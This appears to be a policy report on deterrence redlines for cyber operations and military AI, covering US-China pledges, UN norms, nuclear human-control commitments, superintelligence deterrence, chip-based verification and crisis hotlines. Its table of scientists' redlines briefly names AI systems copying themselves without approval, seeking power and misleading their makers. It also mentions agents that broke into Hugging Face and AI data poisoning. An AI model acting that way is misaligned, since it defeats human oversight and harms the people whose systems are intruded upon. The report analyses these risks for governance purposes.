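Suppose the redline is so vague that the attacker sees only a 40 per cent chance of a response. The expected loss falls to 8, and the intrusion becomes worthwhile. With these numbers, the attacker is deterred only if it thinks a response is more than 50 per cent likely. The victim could compensate for a vague redline with better attribution. If it could identify the attacker 80 per cent of the time, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 0.4 × 40, or 12.8, which is enough to deter.

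Another solution is to publish a list of protected targets. Suppose this raises attackers' estimate of the chance of a response to 80 per cent for listed targets, but lowers it to 10 per cent for all others, because they conclude that the victim cares less about those.

| Target | Value to attacker | Expected cost under a vague line | Expected cost under the list | Effect of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
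| Power grid (listed) | 10 | 8 | 16 | Becomes safe |
| Software firm (unlisted) | 10 | 8 | 2 | Still attacked |
| University (unlisted) | 4 | 8 | 2 | Becomes a target |

Listing protected targets, such as the power grid, leaves the unlisted university more exposed. The vague redline deterred attacks on the university because they were not worth even a modest risk of punishment. *Beyond the Red Line* (Herzog, 2012) describes the same problem with Israel's redline on Iran's nuclear programme, where an opponent may infer that it is "permitted" to do anything short of the line. A government can reduce this problem by stating that it may also punish attacks on unlisted targets. This deters attacks on the university as long as attackers think a response is more than 20 per cent likely.

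Mishra writes in *Unclear Thresholds for Escalatory Dynamics in Cyberspace Undermine Deterrence* that many scholars have opposed clear thresholds for cyberattacks because ambiguity leaves a government free to choose its response. Hurel and Mott of RUSI recommend balancing ambiguity with credible signals. A government can get much of the benefit of both by stating clearly which act is forbidden and keeping the consequence vague. If the attacker in the example thinks its loss from punishment is equally likely to be 20 or 60, the average is still 40, and an 80 per cent chance of a response still deters it.

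On 4 September 1962, John F. Kennedy named the weapons and forces he would not accept in Cuba, including offensive missiles, but said only that "the gravest issues would arise" if they appeared. Nikita Khrushchev had already decided to send the missiles, so even a clear demand came too late. Data on economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000 are more encouraging for specific demands. About 74 per cent of threats made them, and these threats succeeded more often than the others. Only 47 per cent specified the consequences.

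### The 2015 pledge against commercial theft

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly help others to do so. The pledge did not cover spying on each other's governments and armed forces. Obama had already made the threat of punishment for commercial hacking more credible. In May 2014, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial espionage. In April 2015, Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers, and a week before Xi's visit he said he was preparing measures that would strain relations if the problem continued.

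The American security company FireEye then looked for a change in Chinese behaviour. *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them against American organisations. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

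But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it partly to American pressure and the public exposure of Chinese hackers, and partly to Xi's reforms. Xi was centralising military cyber operations and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. The 2014 indictments may have demonstrated a redline, but the reforms were happening around the same time, so timing alone can't show how much each contributed to the decline. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the apparent decline could be due to hackers getting better at hiding.

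After the pledge, thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one American technology company, intruders collected data about navigation software, which could be useful to both a manufacturer and an air force. To tell whether the theft broke the pledge, an investigator would have to know who used the data. The redline was fairly precise, but American officials could not easily verify compliance.

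Later judgements were less favourable. CrowdStrike's *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* reported that Chinese activity was rising again, although hackers now looked for specific information instead of taking whatever they could find. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but acknowledged that the number of attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015. The pledge probably reinforced a decline that had already begun, and its influence faded as relations worsened and the two countries began a trade war.

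### The UN norms

Also in 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. For example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, harm the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

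The norms describe forbidden acts but not the consequences for committing them, and no court or agency decides whether a state has broken them. The norm on infrastructure covers only operations that both violate a state's existing legal obligations and intentionally damage infrastructure or impair its use. A state that has gained access to a power grid but not yet disrupted it could therefore claim to have complied.

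The European think tank interface has proposed seven more concrete "red flags" for irresponsible state operations. One is preparing to cause physical disruption, which would cover the waiting intruder. Another is losing control of an operation, as Russian military hackers did in 2017 when they released the destructive program NotPetya in Ukraine and it spread to companies worldwide. This red flag could also apply to an AI agent that moves beyond its intended target.

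UN members continued to discuss the norms in working groups open to every state. In July 2025, they agreed by consensus to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was due to begin work in 2026. The plan calls for annual plenary meetings, smaller groups on particular subjects, and a review every five years. Because the forum decides by consensus, any major power can block a new rule, but governments will be able to explain regularly how they interpret the existing ones. For example, a delegate could ask whether a rival counts the company that stores hospitals' data as critical infrastructure.

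### The list Biden gave Putin

In May 2021, Russian-speaking criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the US east coast for five days. When Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva on 16 June, Biden gave Putin a list of 16 sectors that he said should be off limits to attack. He also said the United States had considerable cyber capabilities and would respond if Russia violated these basic rules. Like Kennedy over Cuba, Biden was more specific about the forbidden acts than about the response.

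The sectors on Biden's list came from an existing American definition of critical infrastructure. They included energy, water and health care, but also "commercial facilities", a category that covers casinos and stadiums. The list covered so much of the economy that Putin could reasonably doubt that Washington would defend all of it. It was also addressed to the Russian government, although criminals had carried out the recent attacks and Moscow denied responsibility for them. Biden wanted Russia both to refrain from attacks and to act against criminals on its territory.

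On 2 July, the Russian-speaking gang REvil used flaws in software from the American company Kaseya to attack as many as 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin a week later, and REvil's websites soon went offline, though it was unclear who was responsible. In September, another gang, BlackMatter, attacked a farm cooperative in Iowa, even though food and agriculture was on Biden's list. BlackMatter had said it avoided critical infrastructure, but when the cooperative protested, the gang replied that the cooperative was too small to count as critical infrastructure.

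Russia arrested 14 suspected members of REvil in January 2022 at Washington's request. The arrests were the clearest sign that Biden's demands had some effect, but cooperation broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

The number of attacks did not fall. Organisations in critical sectors reported 649 ransomware attacks to the FBI between June and December 2021, 870 in 2022 and 1,193 in 2023. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. Ransom payments fell in 2022 but exceeded $1 billion in 2023, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, disrupting payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the United States and exposing the data of about 190 million people.

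The list may have influenced the Russian state more than it influenced criminals. In March 2022, Biden warned that Russia might answer Western sanctions with cyberattacks on American infrastructure, but no large destructive attack became public that year. Putin may have taken Biden's threat seriously, or he may have wanted to avoid a wider war while his forces were fighting in Ukraine.

### Volt Typhoon

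Most American redlines concerned damage, but Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group suspected of preparing to disrupt US infrastructure, had gained access without causing any. Its hackers mainly used legitimate administrative tools already on their victims' networks, so engineers had little malicious code to find. In February 2024, American agencies said the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They remained in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts for more than 300 days.

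China publicly accused American agencies of inventing the story. But according to sources cited by the Wall Street Journal in April 2025, Wang Lei, a senior cyber official from China's foreign ministry, linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting with American officials in Geneva in December 2024. Although his remarks were indirect, most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

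No transcript is public, and Beijing did not confirm the account. The Americans already believed that China was responsible, so they may have heard an admission in an ambiguous complaint about Taiwan. If they understood Wang correctly, Beijing was using the intrusions to support its own redline against intervention over Taiwan, and access to American utilities was part of the punishment it threatened. The United States could not then easily threaten China into giving up that access, because China would lose a way to deter the United States.

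A mutual promise to stay out of civilian infrastructure might have better prospects, since China accuses the United States of similar intrusions. In September 2026, Xiao suggested that the two governments identify protected categories of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. However, she proposed this as part of their cooperation against criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Getting armed forces to accept such a list would be much harder.

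The understandings that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced in September and November 2026 did not include a public list of protected networks. AI was also making intrusions cheaper. In the numerical example, the intrusion was worth 10 points to the attacker after paying its hackers. If AI agents saved 8 points in labour, the intrusion would be worth 18, and even an 80 per cent chance of a response would no longer deter the attacker.

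### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the strongest candidate for a shared redline, because an intruder would also suffer if its victim panicked. Suppose each side would lose 100,000 points in a nuclear war. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the victim mistakes spying for the start of an attack and launches its missiles, the intruder's expected loss rises by 100 points. This gives the intruder a reason to stay out even if nobody threatens to punish it. But an intruder confident of staying hidden may still think the risk is negligible.

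Experts from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a joint report on these dangers in 2021. According to Jiang, the American and Chinese governments did not adopt the points from this Track 2 work. He now recommends that they explore a promise not to attack AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks. The promise would also cover data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information an AI system learns from or uses.

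Both governments would have to decide what belongs to a nuclear command network. American early-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, so an attack on its communications during a conventional war could also cut off nuclear forces. Jiang notes that nuclear command networks can be widely dispersed and include civilian systems. Neither government wants to give its rival a map of these networks, so they could instead put off limits any system that carries missile warnings or orders to nuclear forces, wherever it is. An intruder might still enter such a system by mistake, so each government would need to move its nuclear communications off shared networks where possible.

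Rival powers would also have to decide whether to forbid spying. A ban on sabotage alone would be easier to accept, but it would leave the main danger, which is that a victim could mistake spying for sabotage. A ban on all intrusions would remove the need to judge an intruder's purpose, but each side would lose intelligence that might warn it of an attack, and neither could prove that it had left the other's networks.

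Rival powers have agreed before to protect some of each other's sensitive systems. The 1972 US-Soviet arms agreements forbade interference with the satellites each side used to check compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, contained a similar ban until it expired in February 2026. But these agreements allowed each side to watch the other's satellites and did not require either to give up spying.

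A complete ban could also make an intrusion more alarming. If Washington and Beijing had both promised to stay out, an American officer who found Chinese software in a warning network might conclude that Beijing would have broken its word only to prepare for war. But the software might predate the promise, or a third country might have planted it. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on a deadline for removing their existing software and on how to treat any found later.

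## Setting redlines for military AI

The United States and China have accepted one limit on military AI in writing: humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Governments and researchers have proposed many others. A limit is more likely to last if both sides want it, neither gives up an advantage by keeping it, and each can detect the other's breaches. None of the proposals clearly meets all three conditions.

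### Human control over nuclear use

Britain and France joined the United States in its 2022 promise to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. By then, members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had already agreed that humans must make the final decision.

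When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also wanted their countries to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese account was almost identical, so officials had probably settled the wording beforehand. Neither president said what he would do if the other broke it, so their commitment is closer to a shared principle than to a redline backed by a threat.

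Members of the Track 2 dialogue have since described the commitment in different ways. Colin Kahl, replying to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, writes that humans rather than AI should control decisions on nuclear use, which is close to the original. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao writes that the presidents agreed to always keep nuclear weapons themselves under human control. Sun's version would also cover how forces move, guard and target the weapons, which the Lima sentence does not mention.

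Russia has not joined the statement. Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, so in principle a human decides in Russia too, but it has made no matching commitment about AI.

Leaders can easily accept a ban on machines ordering a launch because they do not want to hand over that decision. The ban would take away an advantage only from a state that fears an attack might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, since an automatic system could retaliate without them. Other states would find a breach nearly impossible to detect because a machine's launch order could look the same from outside as a president's.

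### The UN votes

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which did not oppose it, must have abstained.

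The United States, Britain and France therefore voted against a demand for something they had promised three years earlier, possibly because the resolution covers whole command systems, while their promise covers only critical actions. The United States also objected to UN rules on AI in general. Its delegation said that a companion resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the nuclear resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

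States without nuclear weapons have continued to press the issue. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). In June 2026, UN members and private organisations held the first UN meeting devoted to military AI and international security (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026). The nuclear powers seem more willing to accept this limit from one another than from other countries.

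### What AI may still do before the decision

A president can make the final decision and still depend on AI for the warning, the analysis and the list of options. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. If an AI system had combined the satellite data with other signs of danger and produced a confident written assessment, a human would still have been in charge but might have found it harder to disagree with it.

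Accuracy figures can also mislead. Suppose an attack comes on one day in a million, and a warning system detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. An officer who knows only that the system is right on 99.99 per cent of days might assume an alarm is almost certainly real. An attack is more likely in a crisis, and the officer would have to adjust for that too, within minutes.

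Sun proposes that the two governments divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into stages and look for the risks that AI adds at each one. They might agree, for example, that leaders should never consider a launch based on one AI system's warning until a different kind of sensor has confirmed it. The United States already prefers to check satellite warnings against radar. Such a rule would require little of either government, but outsiders could not see whether officers followed it.

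Kahl would add a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command. Jiang recommends a similar pledge for cyber operations. The victim might at least find traces of an intrusion but would struggle to prove that AI had carried it out. A ban on interference by any means would avoid that problem.

### The Shenzhen understanding

On 20 November 2026, Scott Bessent described to CNBC an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi on military AI, but no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contains it. AsiaOne quotes Bessent giving three versions, which differ from one another and from the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

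| Account | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, first version | "Any military decisions" that AI makes | Humans are always involved |
| Bessent, second version | "Major military actions" | AI does not act autonomously |
| Bessent, third version | The launch of a "major military operation" | A human is involved |
| Xinhua | AI in general | AI always remains under human control |

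Many warships carry guns that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. Bessent's first version would forbid this unless a sailor took part in each decision to fire. His third version would allow it, and would also allow a machine to choose every target in a war that a general had started. The third version would restrict governments very little, since a government is unlikely to start a major operation without a person's approval.

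The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi called for human control of AI, but not that Trump agreed. Xinhua's longer Korean-language report adds that Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation alongside agriculture and energy. The Chinese phrase had also been used earlier, at the September summit in Washington, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

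The public record does not show whether Bessent described a private understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish or applied Xi's general remark to military operations. He is the treasury secretary, and no published order requires American officers to follow what he described. Xinhua reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, where they could put the understanding in writing.

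### Twenty targets in ten minutes

Suppose an AI system chooses 20 targets during a battle and a commander approves all of them, spending 30 seconds on each. If giving approval counts as human involvement, this process satisfies all of Bessent's versions. But in 30 seconds the commander could do little more than look at an image and a short summary that the same system had prepared.

If the system is wrong about one target in ten, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 targets in a batch are correct is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. A commander who approves all 20 has probably approved at least one mistake. One such batch is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful commander would also approve all 20 if they were correct. The chance of 100 correct targets in a row is about 1 in 38,000, so a commander who approved 100 without rejecting any would almost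 certainly be missing the system's errors.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers using an AI system called Lavender often spent about 20 seconds on a suspected militant in Gaza before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently.

A rival would see the 20 strikes but not the approvals, and could not learn much from their speed. Twenty analysts working at the same time could each have spent ten minutes on one target, and the strikes would have come just as quickly. The rival would need the commander's records, including how often people rejected the machine's choices, and few armed forces would hand those over during a war.

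Sun warns that the human role in such systems is often reduced to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". He wants demonstrable human control, with a person approving or closely supervising nuclear command and the choice of targets for lethal attacks. He would allow more autonomy in surveillance and logistics. A stricter agreement could keep this division and require that an officer see evidence from a second source, have time to examine it and be free to reject a target without punishment.

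Such an agreement would slow down whichever side relied more on machines. Qi Haotian writes in the Tsinghua collection that neither country is likely to volunteer concessions on its advantage in military AI. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the agreement reached at UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The loosest reading of the Shenzhen understanding is therefore the most likely to survive, because it requires no change.

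Kahl's proposal for peacetime encounters has better prospects. It would require a human to authorise any use of weapons, including by AI-enabled platforms, when American and Chinese aircraft or ships meet. Neither side expects to fire in these encounters, so both would lose little by accepting the rule. The other side would also notice a shot and could ask about it, even if it could not immediately establish who or what had fired.

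### The race to superintelligence

Some proposed redlines concern the development of AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argued that a race to superintelligence could lead to sabotage or war. A state that built superintelligence first might be able to dominate its rivals, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would have reason to stop it in either case.

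Hendrycks and his two co-authors called the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each government would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected its rivals to wreck the project. A rival could begin by spying on a threatening project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on power stations and data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this situation already existed to some extent and that states should make it more stable. They recommended that governments explain the steps of this escalation to each other, build data centres away from cities and let rivals inspect some projects.

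They were most concerned about AI systems that carry out AI research with little human help, each generation building a better successor. This could put one side ahead too quickly for anyone else to catch up. Qi describes a related danger in which better reconnaissance lets the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, so the weaker side might feel it had to use them or lose them.

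In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that a state might not notice a rival's breakthrough in time, know when to act, or delay the project much by sabotaging it. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warned that poor information could also lead a state to attack a harmless project. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while the AI scheme depends on attacking first to stop a project. A state whose data centres were attacked might strike back.

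Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that nuclear thresholds have never been perfectly clear either, and that rivals can make theirs clearer by talking. They also doubted that a huge AI project could stay secret, because AI companies are vulnerable to spies and hackers. Their argument is plausible for a project that needs thousands of staff and several large data centres, but less convincing for a new training method, which a few researchers could keep secret until it worked.

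An example with invented numbers shows how inspection can prevent sabotage. Suppose a state would lose 100 points if its rival gained dominance and 20 points from the consequences of sabotaging the rival's project, and that sabotage would always work. The state gains from sabotage if it thinks the chance of dominance is above 20 per cent. If it puts the chance at 30 per cent, it expects to lose 30 points by waiting, so it attacks. If inspectors persuade it that the chance is only 15 per cent, it expects to lose 15 points by waiting, so it holds back. The rival therefore benefits from admitting inspectors to a harmless project, provided they do not learn enough to copy it.

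The threshold is the weakest part of the scheme. AI models already do some of the work of AI research, and their share can grow without any obvious point at which people have stopped directing it. The limit would also constrain the leading country most. The United States wants to keep its technological lead, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to use that lead to build something no rival could match.

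### The scientists' redlines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists. In March 2024, participants in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, proposed five redlines for AI systems. The redlines are for AI in general, but each would affect military work.

| What no AI system should do | Could a rival see a breach? | Do both governments want the limit? | Who would give up an advantage? |
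|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Perhaps if a copy escaped, but not inside a laboratory | Both fear an escape but want faster research | The country with the best research models |
| Unduly increase its own power and influence | Rarely, because "unduly" is vague | Probably | Neither, or very little |
| Greatly help people design weapons of mass destruction | Yes, by testing a released model | Yes, especially to stop terrorists | Companies that release open models |
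| Carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own | Yes for released models, no for secret ones | For criminals, but perhaps not for their own forces | Both countries' cyber forces |
| Consistently mislead its makers or regulators about crossing the other lines | Only if a test exposed the deception | Yes | Neither |

The cyber redline forbids systems from being *able* to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious harm, so a model would cross it before harming anyone. Testers can look for a dangerous ability before release, while a rule about conduct might not take effect until after an attack. But armed forces want some of the abilities the scientists would forbid. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may already have come close to crossing this redline, depending on what counts as serious harm.

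At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists asked governments for enforceable redlines and an international body to coordinate the work. That September, a wider group of scientists and public figures called on governments to agree on AI redlines by the end of 2026. In early December, no such agreement was in place. The ban on helping people design weapons of mass destruction is the most likely of the five to be agreed, because both Washington and Beijing want to keep these weapons from terrorists, but it would not restrain what the two countries' militaries do to each other.

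### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek this "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

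The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so Burnham could propose the compact to all three at once. But the compact is a set of principles with no stated threshold for military systems, and the United States would probably resist it. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Both governments could sign a general promise of oversight without giving up anything. Independent checks would be a bigger concession, since inspectors might learn how to copy an advanced model.

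### How rivals could check

Kahl describes two obstacles to checking limits on military AI. The same software may run in civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI may look identical to one that does not. Inspecting the software could expose weaknesses in the weapons, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control generally.

Limits on the largest AI projects are more promising, because training the most capable models takes many specialised chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could take a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check whether the snapshots matched the record.

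Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1 per cent of them for a forbidden project. If inspectors chose 300 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the forbidden chips, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If the country hid the same 10,000 chips in a building it had not declared, this method would find none of them, so inspectors would also need to track chip sales and look for unexplained electricity use.

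Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), concluded that states could eventually combine six fairly independent kinds of check, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Engineers still have to build or thoroughly test many of the tools. These methods would help verify a limit on the race to superintelligence but would do little to verify a limit on deployed weapons, because a small chip in a drone can run a model that someone trained long before.

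For military systems, Kahl suggests that the two sides exchange their principles for testing AI and documents about their procedures, but not code. They could also notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and report safety lessons afterwards. A Chinese officer who had read the American approval procedure and seen it used in an exercise still could not verify what happened in a war, but would know what the procedure required and could ask about a strike that seemed too fast to have followed it.

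## Setting up crisis lines and incident warnings

An incident channel is an agreed line for warning a rival about a dangerous event and answering its questions. An officer who wants to ask a rival about a suspicious strike, for example, needs to reach someone who is allowed to answer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up several such channels during the Cold War. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create one for AI but have published very little about how it will work.

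### The 1963 hotline

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the hotline to 1958, when Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested to American officials that the two leaders should have a direct link. Negotiations stalled until after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, during which Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

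The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) specified teleprinters for the hotline, not the red telephone usually shown in films. These machines type out text sent over a telegraph line. According to Simon and Simon, the governments chose text because hasty decisions, emotional outbursts or mistranslation during a telephone call could make war more likely. A written message gives leaders time to think and lets their advisers check the original wording.

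The governments did not list the events that would justify a message. In December 1962, American negotiators suggested reserving the link for emergencies that moved too fast for normal consultations, but thought it unnecessary and undesirable to define them all in advance, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. Presidents can judge for themselves whether a crisis is serious enough, but a duty officer who has to decide whether to report an AI accident needs clearer instructions.

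### The hotline in the 1967 war

The hotline carried only New Year greetings until 5 June 1967. That day Israel attacked Egypt, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to write to Lyndon Johnson. His message took 12 minutes to reach Washington, according to *The Liberty Incident*. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the war counts 20 messages in six days.

The most useful of them concerned the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked off the Egyptian coast on 8 June. Johnson sent aircraft to the scene. Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war, so he told Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why. In recollections published by the State Department, Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, called this a very successful use of the line and said it had made a big impression on the Russians.

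Other messages went less well. Johnson's first one began "Comrade Kosygin", because American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts how to address the premier. The Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

On 6 June, Johnson proposed a ceasefire followed by a prompt withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and in the meantime the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson thought the United States would probably still have agreed to the withdrawal Kosygin wanted. Moscow could reach the White House within minutes but had not kept its own UN ambassador up to date.

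On 10 June, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the words "including military". Johnson replied calmly, and the tension eased once Israel had accepted ceasefire arrangements. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, and that it works less well when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it. A hotline also helps only when a government wants to clear something up. Simon and Simon note that this one went unused for more than three weeks before the war, even after Moscow had given Egypt false information about Israeli troop movements.

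### Agreements on accidents and naval incidents

On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The country whose weapon was involved would try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches beyond its own territory in the direction of the other.

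The 1971 agreement also requires each side to warn the other when its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with the system or its communications, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The negotiators were thinking of jamming and technical faults, but the wording also fits a cyber intrusion. The side that notices the interference must report it even if it does not yet know the cause, which gives an innocent rival a chance to explain before being accused.

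Naval encounters were a more frequent danger. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and sometimes collided. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, captains may not stage mock attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's passing ships, shine searchlights onto their bridges or interfere with their formations. Ships watching an exercise must stay far enough away not to endanger it. Captains announce their manoeuvres with internationally recognised signals, and the two navies later added their own. The Soviet side wanted a minimum distance between ships, but the negotiators did not set one.

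The two navies report incidents through their attachés, and officers from both meet every year to review them. These reviews were mostly private and technical, so an admiral could admit that a captain had behaved badly without embarrassing his government. Sean Lynn-Jones reported in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but the annual meetings continued after relations worsened.

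The rules could not stop a collision that someone had ordered. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to pass through its waters. The two governments settled the legal question the following year.

American and Chinese officers hold a similar yearly review under their maritime agreement. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and discussed how well their forces had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

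### The nuclear risk reduction centres

A president cannot deal with every missile test, so in September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the Defence Ministry. Staff exchange messages day and night, in standard formats, about missile launches, inspections and weapons movements. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

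Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, wanted the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to help manage crises too. The American and Soviet governments limited the centres to routine notifications and kept the hotline for leaders. Routine traffic helps in an emergency because staff already know that the equipment works and what a normal message looks like. An AI channel used only in emergencies would not give its staff that experience.

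### From missiles to computer networks

In June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin adapted this system to cyber incidents. The two countries' emergency response teams would exchange technical data about malicious software that appeared to come from the other country. Officials could use the link between the risk reduction centres to ask about a worrying intrusion. A new secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

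On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used the link between the centres to complain about Russian interference in the vote. Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails months earlier. The message reportedly described hostile activity from servers in Russia and called interference unacceptable. American officials said the Russian reply was noncommittal.

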